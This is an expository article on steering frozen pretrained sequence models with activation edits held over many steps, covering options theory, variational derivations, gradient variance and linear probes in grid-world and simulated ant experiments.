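# Hierarchical control of pretrained sequence models through activation editing

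## Frozen models, activation edits and actions that last

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a series, such as the next word of a text or the next movement of a robot. Hierarchical control through activation editing directs such a model after training without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. A second network alters the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it runs, and may keep one alteration in place for many steps. A single choice, such as "go to the red cell", then governs a long series of small movements that the pretrained model produces.

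The method combines two lines of research, hierarchical reinforcement learning and activation steering. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error and choose among whole courses of action as well as single actions. The field still uses the definition of such a course of action that Sutton, Precup and Singh gave in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). Activation steering developed in work on language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites, as part of the technique's history, a 2022 experiment in which researchers used gradient descent to find vectors that made a model generate a target sentence when added to its activations.

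Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, combined activation edits to a frozen model with actions that last. They hypothesised that a model trained to predict only one action at a time nevertheless forms representations of lasting actions in its activations. This is hard to test because organised behaviour can have several sources. If a model under such control visits red, then blue, then green, that organisation might come from what the network learned in pretraining, from the controller that researchers trained on top of it, or from the task itself, if the researchers built it out of subgoals.

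### Next-step prediction, the residual stream and freezing

The models in question are autoregressive: they produce one item, append it to the series, and use the longer series to produce the next. For text, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the pretraining objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

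where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the item at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Training raises the probability that the model gives to whatever actually came next. No term in the formula refers to a plan or a goal. A goal can still matter indirectly, though. If a walker in the recorded data is heading for a red cell, a network whose activations register that destination after the first few moves will predict the remaining moves better than one whose activations do not. Gradient descent can therefore lower the prediction error by building an internal record of the destination, even though nobody labelled it.

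Such a record would have to sit somewhere in the model's activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines the residual stream as the representation that passes between the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. At each position in the series the stream is one vector. A layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) writes the first half of a layer as

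$$g^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell-1)}$ is the stream from the layer below, LN rescales it to a standard size, and $a^{(\ell)}$ is attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions. The second half of the layer, a small feedforward network, adds its output to $g^{(\ell)}$ in the same way.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so a change made halfway up the network remains in the sum that later layers read. *Don't Lose Focus* notes that a change to the residual stream alters the attention queries, keys and values and the feedforward outputs all at once. Later positions attend to some of those altered values, so an edit at one step can still influence the model several steps later, after the edit is no longer applied.

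Freezing a model means holding $\theta$ constant while training something else, here the parameters of a controller. The training signal still passes backwards through the frozen layers to reach the controller, but it does not change them. Turning the edits off therefore restores the original model exactly. Freezing also narrows the possible explanations of a result. If a four-legged robot walks to a blue cell under an edit, the ability to walk almost certainly comes from the frozen layers, since a single matrix inserted at one layer cannot produce a gait alone. However, the controller may have supplied the choice of blue.

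### Two forms of edit

Let $e$ be the activation at some layer and step. A steering vector replaces it with

$$e + v$$

where $v$ is the same whatever $e$ happens to be. A linear controller replaces it with

$$e + Ue$$

where $U$ is a square matrix, so that the amount added is itself computed from $e$. Kobayashi and colleagues use this second form.

An invented model whose activations have only two numbers makes the difference visible. Suppose the first number is positive when the red cell lies to the right and negative when it lies to the left, and suppose that later layers turn a larger second number into a stronger tendency to move right. Take

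$$v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $U$ by an activation copies the first number into the second slot and puts zero in the first.

| Where red lies | Activation $e$ | $e + v$ | $Ue$ | $e + Ue$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| To the left | (−1, 3) | (−1, 5) | (0, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Straight ahead | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

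The steering vector amounts to "move right", while the linear controller is closer to "move towards red". The two edits agree exactly on the first row. On the second, the vector pushes right, away from red, and the controller pushes left, towards it. When red is straight ahead, the vector still pushes right and the controller adds nothing.

The choice between adding a vector and applying a matrix may not matter much for a single step, since a controller that picks a new vector every time can pick one that suits that step. It matters a good deal when the controller holds one choice for twenty steps. A held vector changes the activation by the same amount at every step, while the change from a held matrix depends on the current activation. A linear controller can therefore apply a simple feedback rule without choosing a new matrix.

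This contrast needs two qualifications. A steering vector adds a constant amount, but its effect on the model's output varies because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* points out, the effect depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. An edit can also vary over time without depending on the activation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which deals with image generators, the vectors follow a fixed schedule over the sampling process, without feedback, and are the same for every prompt and every token in a given stream.

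The same work shows how the two forms are related when $U$ has rank one. In that case $U = ba^\top$, a column vector times a row vector, and $Ue$ is the fixed direction $b$ multiplied by the number $a^\top e$. A rank-one linear controller therefore acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the current activation. The matrix in the example has rank one, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$.

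Some familiar interventions are linear controllers. One is directional ablation, which *Angular Steering* (2025) discusses alongside activation addition. It removes an activation's component along a chosen unit vector $\hat d$, giving $h' = h - \hat d \hat d^\top h$. This is $e + Ue$ with $e = h$ and $U = -\hat d \hat d^\top$. If $\hat d$ is $(1, 0)$, then $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ becomes $(0, 3)$, so the edit subtracts 2 from the first coordinate in one case and adds 1 to it in the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes a more general edit, $a \mapsto Wa + b$, which reduces to a steering vector when $W$ is the identity matrix and to a linear controller when $b$ is zero and $W$ is the identity plus $U$.

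The extra flexibility requires more parameters. In a residual stream 256 numbers wide, the width Kobayashi and colleagues used, a steering vector has 256 entries and a full matrix has 65,536. A rank-16 matrix, stored as two thin matrices, needs 8,192. Kobayashi and colleagues took the low-rank idea from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a low-rank addition to a model's weights. They used rank 16 in one of their two environments and a full matrix in the other.

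### Rewards and credit

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Yang and colleagues describe text generation in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model.

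Policy gradient methods improve a policy by trying it. The agent acts, some attempts turn out better than others, and the method shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. In symbols,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\, Q_\pi(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes action $A_t$ more likely in state $S_t$, and $Q_\pi$ is the expected total reward after taking that action. In practice $Q_\pi$ is unknown, so REINFORCE, the oldest method of this family, substitutes the total reward the agent received in that attempt. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

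The noise is worst when the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only for completing the whole task. If the agent never completes the task by chance, every attempt scores zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. If it does, the single reward comes after perhaps several hundred actions, and REINFORCE without discounting gives them all the same credit, including the wasted steps. Working out which actions deserved the credit is called the credit assignment problem.

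*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher whose experiment has just produced a result. The researcher made a few high-level decisions, such as how to preprocess the data and which metric to use, and carried them out in thousands of keystrokes. Reviewing the decisions is a far more promising way to explain the result than reviewing the keystrokes. An agent can explain its results this way only if it also makes high-level decisions.

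### Options

Sutton and colleagues formalized such a decision as an option, which has three parts, $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

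The agent takes the option in a state in $\mathcal{I}$, and $\pi$ selects an action. The environment moves to a new state $s'$, where the option ends with probability $\beta(s')$. If it does not end, $\pi$ selects the next action, and this repeats until the option ends and the agent chooses again. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, the termination condition is that the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door.

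A single action is then an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can use the same procedure to choose between long and short courses of action. Running option $a$ until it ends and then option $b$ until it ends forms a new option. The framework also allows semi-Markov options, whose ending can depend on events since the option began and not only on the present state. For example, an option that times out after ten steps must count its steps.

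Their main illustration is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two ready-made options, one for each hallway leading out of it, and the agent also has four single moves that take it in the wrong direction a third of the time. The planning method starts from the value of the goal and spreads accurate values outwards in repeated passes. The accurate region grew by one cell per pass with single moves, but covered the whole grid after two passes with hallway options.

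That goal was itself a hallway, which Sutton and colleagues call a particularly favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the agent could never completely solve the task with hallway options alone and needed single moves as well. More generally, an agent with access to all single actions can in principle always do as well as one with options, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched set of options can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour.

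An agent that follows options chooses its actions according to both its present state and the option it is following. As Sutton and colleagues remark, the options for picking up an object and for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. Working out which option the agent is following should therefore help to predict its next action, which is the task of a sequence model trained on the agent's recorded behaviour.

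The parts of an option map fairly easily onto an edited model. The frozen model with a given edit applied corresponds to $\pi$, and whatever decides to remove or replace the edit corresponds to $\beta$. Klissarov and colleagues note that many systems let an option begin anywhere, and the same is true of an edit that a controller may apply at any step. The metacontroller of Kobayashi and colleagues, a network that generates linear controllers and decides when to replace them, has this structure.

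### What "hierarchical" can mean

Writers on these systems use "hierarchical" in at least three senses. Hierarchy in time, the sense that options capture, means that one subgoal governs many single actions and outlasts each of them. Hierarchy in depth means that early layers run before late ones within a single step and may compute something more abstract for the late layers to turn into a concrete action. Hierarchy of control means that one system sets conditions under which another operates.

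Hierarchy in time, layers within a network, and control of one network by another can each occur without the others. The 1999 hallway agent had hierarchy in time but no layered network. A transformer trained on coin flips has early and late layers, though its data contain no subgoals. A network that picks a new steering vector for each token controls another model, but each choice lasts only one token.

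Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model turns subgoals spanning many steps into single actions over several layers. This would connect two of the senses of hierarchy, because the hierarchy in time would be laid out along the depth of the network. Supporting this claim requires evidence from inside the model. The controller on top is not such evidence, because researchers added it.

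An activation edit should meet three conditions to count as a temporally extended action. It has to persist, so that one choice stays in force over several steps. It has to end by a rule, which can be a learned signal, arrival at a subgoal or just a timer. It also has to be reusable in new orders, so that an edit that means "go to red" at the start of one task still means that in the middle of another. The first two conditions come directly from the definition of an option.

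The reuse requirement is an addition, based on two properties that Klissarov and colleagues look for in a good decomposition. These are modularity, which means a solution to a subtask can be reused without regard to how it works, and compositionality, which means such solutions can be combined to solve larger problems. Without this requirement, an edit that replays one memorised task from beginning to end would qualify. A steering vector that a user leaves on for an entire conversation persists, but it has no rule for when to stop and may never have been tried in sequence with another.

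### The shared testbed

Kobayashi and colleagues built two environments where all this can be checked because the true subgoals are known. In both, an agent must step on coloured cells in the order the task sets and avoid colours that are not next. Each episode starts with the colours, walls and agent in random positions. It ends when the agent completes the sequence, touches a wrong colour or runs out of time. Completing the sequence earns a reward of 1, and any other outcome earns 0.

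The first environment is a grid world with moves in four directions. The second puts a four-legged robot, the ant, on a similar board in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A policy for the ant must set a torque for each of its eight joints at every time step, so it has to handle walking as well as navigation. The episode also ends if the ant's body enters a wall or leaves a permitted range of heights.

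| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 by 7 cells | 4 by 4 cells |
| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Walls | 4 | 1 |
| Step limit | 100 | 500 |
| One subgoal | two colours in a set order | one colour |
| Pretraining tasks | 16, of three subgoals each | 16, of three subgoals each |
| Test task | 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3 | 0-1-2-3 |
| Base model | 6-layer transformer | 8-layer state-space model |

The numbers in the test tasks stand for colours. In the grid world, the four subgoals are the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. A typical pretraining task there is 0-1-4-5-2-3, which has three subgoals, and the test task has six. For the ant, a pretraining task looks like 0-3-2, and the test task has four subgoals instead of three.

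The order of the subgoals makes the test demanding. Four subgoals allow twelve steps from one subgoal to another. The pretraining tasks in each environment contain eight of these steps, and the sixteen tasks are all the three-subgoal sequences that those eight permit. The test tasks use only steps missing from pretraining. In the grid world, for instance, every pretraining task that continues after 0-1 goes on to 4-5 or 6-7, whereas the test requires 2-3. A model that follows the order in its training data will touch a wrong colour and end the episode.

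Imitating familiar sequences therefore leads to poor results on this test, which requires no new skills because every subgoal appears in pretraining. This makes the test a reasonable check on whether skills can be reused in a new order. It is still narrow, because each environment has a single test sequence and the variety comes from the random layouts.

The pretraining data are recordings of expert agents' observations and actions, without rewards, subgoal labels or task descriptions. For the grid world, Kobayashi and colleagues computed shortest-path behaviour exactly. For the ant, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, with extra inputs showing the direction of the shortest path and an extra reward for moving that way. This expert had a success rate of 0.8 on the pretraining tasks and 0.7 on the test task. In their main reinforcement learning comparison, they scale the ant's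 results by the expert's score.

They then trained the base models from scratch on these recordings, ten for each environment from different random starting weights. The loss was

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t} \big[-\ln p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})\big]$$

summed over all recordings, where $a_t$ is the expert's action and $o_{1:t}$ the observations up to that step. The first term trains the model to predict the next action. The second, with weight $\lambda$, trains it to predict the next observation; $\lambda$ was 0 or 0.01 for the grid world and 10 for the ant. The grid-world model is a transformer. The ant's model is Hawk, a state-space model, which is a type of recurrent network that carries a summary of the past forward from step to step in place of attending to every earlier position. Both have a residual stream, so the same edits apply to both.

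The two base models take board layouts and joint readings as input and produce compass moves and torques, so neither is a language model. Going by the layer sizes that Kobayashi and colleagues list, the transformer has only about three million weights in its layers. The researchers present the work as a step towards hierarchical reinforcement learning in large language models, but advise care with the results because the setting is so controlled. This care is warranted because every recording in the pretraining data came from an agent working through a short list of discrete subgoals, and ordinary text is not guaranteed to be produced this way.

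## Theory: why holding one edit for many steps should help

The recordings in the shared testbed contain moves and observations but not the subgoals behind them. In an appendix, Kobayashi and colleagues justify training on such data with a statistical model in which a hidden code selects the behaviour until a hidden switch replaces it. They also argue that if one code governs many moves, a reinforcement learning agent that learns which codes to choose should receive a less noisy signal than one that learns through every move. In both arguments they assume, but do not prove, that a frozen pretrained model turns a small set of codes into useful behaviour.

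### A switch, a code and an action

The model has three quantities at each step $t$. The switch $\beta_t$ is 0 or 1. The controller code $z_t$ is a short vector, eight numbers long in the experiments. A decoder uses it to compute the matrix $U$ of a linear controller. The action $a_t$ is the move the recorded agent made. The residual stream activations up to that step, $e_{\le t}$, represent the history.

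A recording comes about as follows. The switch takes the value 0 or 1 with a probability that depends on the history. If it is 0, the old code stays, so $z_t = z_{t-1}$. If it is 1, a new code comes from a standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The frozen model, with the edit for $z_t$ in place, then gives the probability of each action. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the formula below, in which a letter without a subscript stands for the whole series:

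$$p(\beta, z, a \mid e) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\beta_t \mid e_{\le t})\; p(z_t \mid \beta_t, z_{t-1})\; p(a_t \mid e_{\le t}, z_t)$$

If a walker heads for red for twenty steps and then for blue, the natural explanation uses two codes, with the switch on at steps 1 and 21. *Variational Temporal Abstraction* (2019) had already used a binary switch like this, which selects COPY or UPDATE at each step. The switch replaced an equivalent description by the number and lengths of segments, because those integer variables made learning and inference difficult.

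A new code does not depend on the one it replaces, so the distribution favours no particular order of subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that this encourages codes that can be combined freely. That should help on the test, which uses orders that were missing from pretraining.

In the printed formula, the switch $\beta_t$ depends only on the history. The network that implements it also takes the current code $z_{t-1}$ as input. An option's ending rule normally should depend on the current code, because a sign that one subgoal is finished may be irrelevant to another. Also conditioning $\beta_t$ on $z_{t-1}$ does not change any step of the derivation below.

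### Deriving the lower bound

Training should make the recorded actions probable. Computing their probability exactly would mean adding up every possible pattern of switches, $2^{100}$ of them in a 100-step episode, and integrating over all codes for each. Variational inference avoids this with a second distribution, $q(\beta, z \mid e, a)$, which is a guess at the hidden switches and codes made after seeing the whole recording. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

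$$\log p(a \mid e) = \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(\beta, z, a \mid e)}{q(\beta, z \mid e, a)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(\beta, z, a \mid e)}{q(\beta, z \mid e, a)}\right]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, and it equals the left-hand side when $q$ is the model's exact posterior over the hidden variables. The left-hand side is best read as a product of one-step predictions, each based only on the activations so far, because later activations would reveal earlier moves.

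The guess $q$ also splits into one factor per step for the switch and one for the code. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the bound becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(a_t \mid e_{\le t}, z_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\beta_t)\,\|\,p(\beta_t)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big)\Big]$$

with the conditions on $\beta_t$ and $z_t$ left out for brevity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The bound contains $\log(p/q)$, the same ratio upside down, so both divergences carry minus signs.

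The appendix prints them with plus signs and omits the logarithm from the line before, and both must be errors. Without the logarithm, the inequality would imply that $\log x \ge x$ for a positive number $x$, which is never true. With plus signs, maximising the bound would push the guesses as far as possible from the model's own distributions. The loss that Kobayashi and colleagues minimised has the correct sign, so these errors do not affect the experiments.

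The last term penalizes replacing the code with a specific new one, but not keeping the old one. When $\beta_t = 0$, both distributions put all their probability on the old code, so the divergence is zero. When $\beta_t = 1$, it is the divergence between the guessed distribution of the new code, $\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)$, and the standard normal.

### From a switch to a gate

Gradient descent needs quantities that can change by small amounts, so Kobayashi and colleagues let $\beta_t$ take any value from 0 to 1. At each step an encoder network proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, drawn from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)$, and the gate mixes it with the old one:

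$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

Given the old code, the guess for $z_t$ is now a normal distribution with mean $\beta_t\mu_t + (1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$ and variance $\beta_t^2\Sigma_t$. The model's own distribution has mean $(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$ and variance $\beta_t^2 I$. The gate shifts and rescales both distributions in the same way, which leaves the divergence between them unchanged. For any $\beta_t > 0$, the KL term is therefore again $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))$, whether the gate is open by one hundredth or fully open.

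The training loss charges this price at every step:

$$L(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the metacontroller's parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the divergence relative to prediction errors. The loss includes the divergence even when the gate is closed. Holding a code still lowers the total, because the encoder can set $\mu_t = 0$ and $\Sigma_t = I$ whenever no new information is needed. The proposal is then a draw from the standard normal, and the divergence is zero.

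A proposal that incurs no penalty is also pure noise, so the gate has to keep it out of the code. Suppose a code has the value 2 in some coordinate and the gate stays at 0.1 for fifteen steps while the encoder proposes noise. The old value shrinks by a tenth at each step and ends at about 0.41, plus random variation from the noise. A gate near zero preserves the code, which favors closing the gate during training even though the loss has no term for switching.

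The bound contains a term for the switches. Kobayashi and colleagues eliminate it by assuming that the guess about the switch can rely only on the activations so far. The guess and the model's own distribution can then be the same, which makes their divergence zero. The assumption also allows the switch to work during reinforcement learning, when the future is unknown. It is reasonable here because the agent can observe when it reaches a coloured cell. For tasks where the end of a subtask becomes clear only later, Kobayashi and colleagues suggest letting the switch use future information during training, then training another module to imitate it.

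### The price of a code

For a code with $n$ independent coordinates, the divergence from the standard normal is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big)$$

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, units of information equal to about 1.44 bits each. In an eight-number code where every coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, each coordinate contributes $\frac{1}{2}(4 + 0.01 - 1 + 4.605) \approx 3.81$ nats, for a total of about 30.5. Over an episode of 100 steps, a controller uses about 183 nats if it specifies six such codes, one for each subgoal of the grid-world test task, and about 3,046 if it specifies a new one at every step.

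| Each coordinate | One code | Six codes | 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.1 | 30.5 nats | 183 nats | 3,046 nats |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 6.5 nats | 39 nats | 655 nats |

The encoder sets the precision of the codes, so training can reduce the information each code carries by making it less precise, as in the second row. At any given precision, specifying a code at every step still takes nearly seventeen times as much information as specifying one six times.

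A code lowers the loss only if it improves the predictions by more than the information penalty it adds. A predictor that gave each of the grid world's four moves the same probability would lose $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats per move. Even if a 30.5-nat code removed that loss completely, it would have to stay useful for 22 moves to offset its penalty at $\alpha = 1$. The frozen model already predicts many moves well, so the real improvement per move is smaller, and the code must carry less information or be held longer. Kobayashi and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ there is no penalty on information, so the loss doesn't favor holding a code. Between 0 and 1 the penalty is smaller than the bound requires, so the negative of the loss is no longer guaranteed to lie below the log-probability of the actions.

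The penalty matters because many sets of skills can maximise the likelihood of the same recordings, whether or not they help with new tasks, as *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) points out. The paper therefore minimises the average description length of a skill multiplied by the average number of skills in a recording, while keeping the likelihood high. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) links this objective to learning speed. It derives a lower bound on how much a set of skills changes the difficulty of learning, and one way of minimising that bound gives the same objective. The link is only partial, because lowering a lower bound on difficulty does not guarantee that the difficulty falls.

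Compression can also favor holding one code for too long. If the sixteen pretraining tasks are equally common, naming one of them takes at least $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ nats. Naming its three subgoals separately takes $3 \ln 4 \approx 4.2$ nats, because each code comes from the same distribution, which doesn't account for the orders that never occur. The shortest description is therefore a single code held for the whole task, which would be useless for a new order. Kobayashi and colleagues mostly found such a single early switch when they trained the base model together with the metacontroller. The theory explains why codes should last, but something else, such as what the frozen model can do with one matrix, must make them end at subgoals.

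### Two ways to learn which codes to choose

After this training, a policy that uses only the past must replace the encoder, which used the future. The policy network takes the history $s$ as input, outputs a mean code $\mu_\phi(s)$ and adds standard normal noise $\epsilon$, so that $z = \mu_\phi(s) + \epsilon$. Suppose it chooses codes at $M$ switching times $t_1, \dots, t_M$ and receives one reward $r$ at the end. Kobayashi and colleagues compare two estimates of the gradient for improving $\mu_\phi$.

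One reinforces the low-level actions. It asks how the code changed the probability of each move and carries that information back through the frozen layers:

$$\hat g_{\text{action}} = r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigg[\sum_{t=t_m}^{t_{m+1}-1} \nabla_z \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_{t_m})\Bigg] \nabla_\phi\, \mu_\phi(s_{t_m})$$

The other, which they call internal RL, treats the frozen model as part of the environment and reinforces the codes. The log-probability of a code is $-\frac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_\phi(s)\|^2$ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to the mean is the noise that the policy added. Hence

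$$\hat g_{\text{code}} = r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon_{t_m} \nabla_\phi\, \mu_\phi(s_{t_m})$$

If an episode succeeds, this estimate moves the mean code towards the one the policy happened to draw.

The variance comparison assumes a single switch, so that one code governs the entire episode. In that case the two estimates have the same average, by integration by parts for the normal distribution, and they differ only in noise. With the starting state fixed, their variance splits into two parts:

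$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] = \mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}_z\big(\mathrm{Var}[\hat g \mid z]\big)$$

The first part comes from drawing different codes, and the second from different episodes under the same code. The variance of a vector here means the sum of the variances of its entries, as in *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (2023), which makes a similar comparison for policies with an internal memory.

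| | Variation between codes | Variation under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing actions | Can be zero | Grows with steps and action dimensions |
| Reinforcing codes | Grows with code dimension | Does not grow with steps |

The bottom-right entry does not grow with episode length, but it does grow with the number of dimensions in the noise vector that the reward multiplies. That vector has eight dimensions, so for a reward of 0 or 1, the total variance of $r\epsilon$ is at most 8. Kobayashi and colleagues are slightly too generous in describing the entry as the variance of the reward, which does not scale with anything.

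The growth with steps is easiest to see when the reward carries no information. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the ant succeeds after 500 steps, and the learner subtracts the average reward, leaving $+\frac{1}{2}$ or $-\frac{1}{2}$. Suppose also that the code is a single number, and that raising it by one unit shifts the average torque at each joint by a tenth of that torque's standard deviation. Each joint then adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the variance of the bracketed sum at each step. Eight joints over 500 steps add up to 40, and multiplying by the squared reward gives a variance of 10, compared with 0.25 for the estimate based on codes. The two variances would be equal after about twelve steps.

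Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of the upper limit in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. If the final reward lies between 0 and 1, and the squared length of the log-probability gradient averages at most $C$ at every step, the variance of the gradient estimate is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The limit grows linearly with $H$ because the gradient terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add. More action dimensions make $C$ larger. The same reasoning covers a policy that chooses several codes, with $M$ choices in place of $H$ steps, but the constant then depends on the code's eight dimensions. Making six choices instead of a hundred therefore need not reduce the variance to exactly six hundredths of its original value.

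An upper limit does not show that the variance grows, but Wei and colleagues measured it in two simulated control tasks with a reward only at the end and found more noise relative to the gradient in longer episodes. They also compared GRPO, which scores an episode against others from the same start, with PPO, which uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. On a pendulum task, GRPO needed batches of 4 episodes to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 episodes at 25 steps, and about 65,000 at 200 steps. These results support the concern about long episodes, but they also show that a critic is a remedy that requires no hierarchy. The appendix compares two estimates without critics, so it does not show that held codes would beat a good critic.

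The number of steps also depends partly on how often actions are chosen. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) shows that in stochastic environments the variance of an ordinary policy gradient explodes as the time between actions approaches zero. With shorter time steps, the ant has more torques to set during the same walk, but the policy need not choose more codes if it still switches codes at the same moments.

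A related argument applies to changes in a model's weights. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, add one random perturbation to all of a language model's weights, keep it for a whole episode, and move the weights towards perturbations that earned more reward. The estimate used for this update contains one noise vector per episode rather than a sum over turns. On Sudoku puzzles with 5 or 10 blanks, the method was competitive with reinforcement learning. With 15 blanks, it beat the strongest GRPO baseline by 12.5%, on only 32 evaluation puzzles. They caution that other difficulties can still grow with episode length. On harder puzzles, the rewards of neighbouring perturbations differed less.

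A drawback of reinforcing codes is that the estimate doesn't use the derivative of the frozen model, which shows how each coordinate of the code affects the moves. The action-based estimate uses this derivative, while the code-based estimate relies on chance correlations between noise and reward to find useful directions. Suppose the expected reward rises linearly with the code and the mean code is zero. The action-based estimate then has no variation between codes, whereas the code-based estimate has a variance of nine times the squared slope for an eight-dimensional code. In a 256-number residual stream, the factor would be 257. The advantage of internal RL therefore depends on a small code space as well as on long holds.

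### What only experiments can settle

Low variance helps only when some codes lead to reward more often than others. If changing $z$ had no effect on success, $r\epsilon$ would still have a small variance, but its average would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The difference in reward between codes has to come from how the frozen layers process them, not from holding a code for many steps.

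With a sparse reward, both estimates also stay at zero until some episode succeeds. Suppose each code reliably led to one of the four grid-world subgoals, and a random draw was equally likely to pick any of the four. Six draws would then give the right sequence about once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ episodes, which is often enough to learn from. If each code reached its subgoal only half the time, success would be $2^6 = 64$ times rarer. Reliable codes therefore help with finding the first reward as well as with assigning credit afterwards.

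The lower bound also does not depend on where such codes come from. It holds for a frozen model, for one trained jointly with its controller, and for one whose activations contain no trace of subgoals. If no code could steer a frozen model towards better predictions, the optimal solution would be to send no information. Neither derivation can establish whether next-action training leaves subgoals in the activations in a form that a single matrix can use, because that depends on the trained network.

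## Probing: what activations reveal about longer-term goals

Linear probes directly test whether a network trained to predict next actions represents subgoals in its activations. Researchers record the activations, label each one with the property of interest, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels while keeping the network fixed. If the classifier succeeds, the activations encode the property in a linearly readable form, but the network may not use it.

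### Subgoals in the grid world

Kobayashi and colleagues fed recordings of the expert to their frozen grid-world transformers. At every step, a probe had to name which of the four subgoals the expert was pursuing. It computes

$$p(g_t = g \mid e_{t,l}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_l\, e_{t,l})_g$$

where $e_{t,l}$ is the residual stream at step $t$ after layer $l$ and $W_l$ holds one row of weights per subgoal. The softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training minimised the negative log-probability of the true subgoal, summed over steps. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate probe at each depth for 8,000 steps, repeated this at five points in the base model's pretraining, and averaged over ten base models. Only the probes ever received the subgoal labels.

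The probability that the probes give to the true subgoal rises as the expert's moves accumulate. An ideal observer would behave the same way, updating its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$p(g \mid a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) \propto p(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} p(a_k \mid o_{1:k}, g)$$

If an expert is equally likely to be pursuing 0-1 or 2-3, and each of three moves is twice as likely under 0-1, the odds after those moves are eight to one in favor of 0-1. Kobayashi and colleagues regard their result as consistent with the theory that a sequence predictor with unlimited data infers hidden causes in this way. They report a rising curve but not a match with the exact probabilities, which would be stronger evidence.

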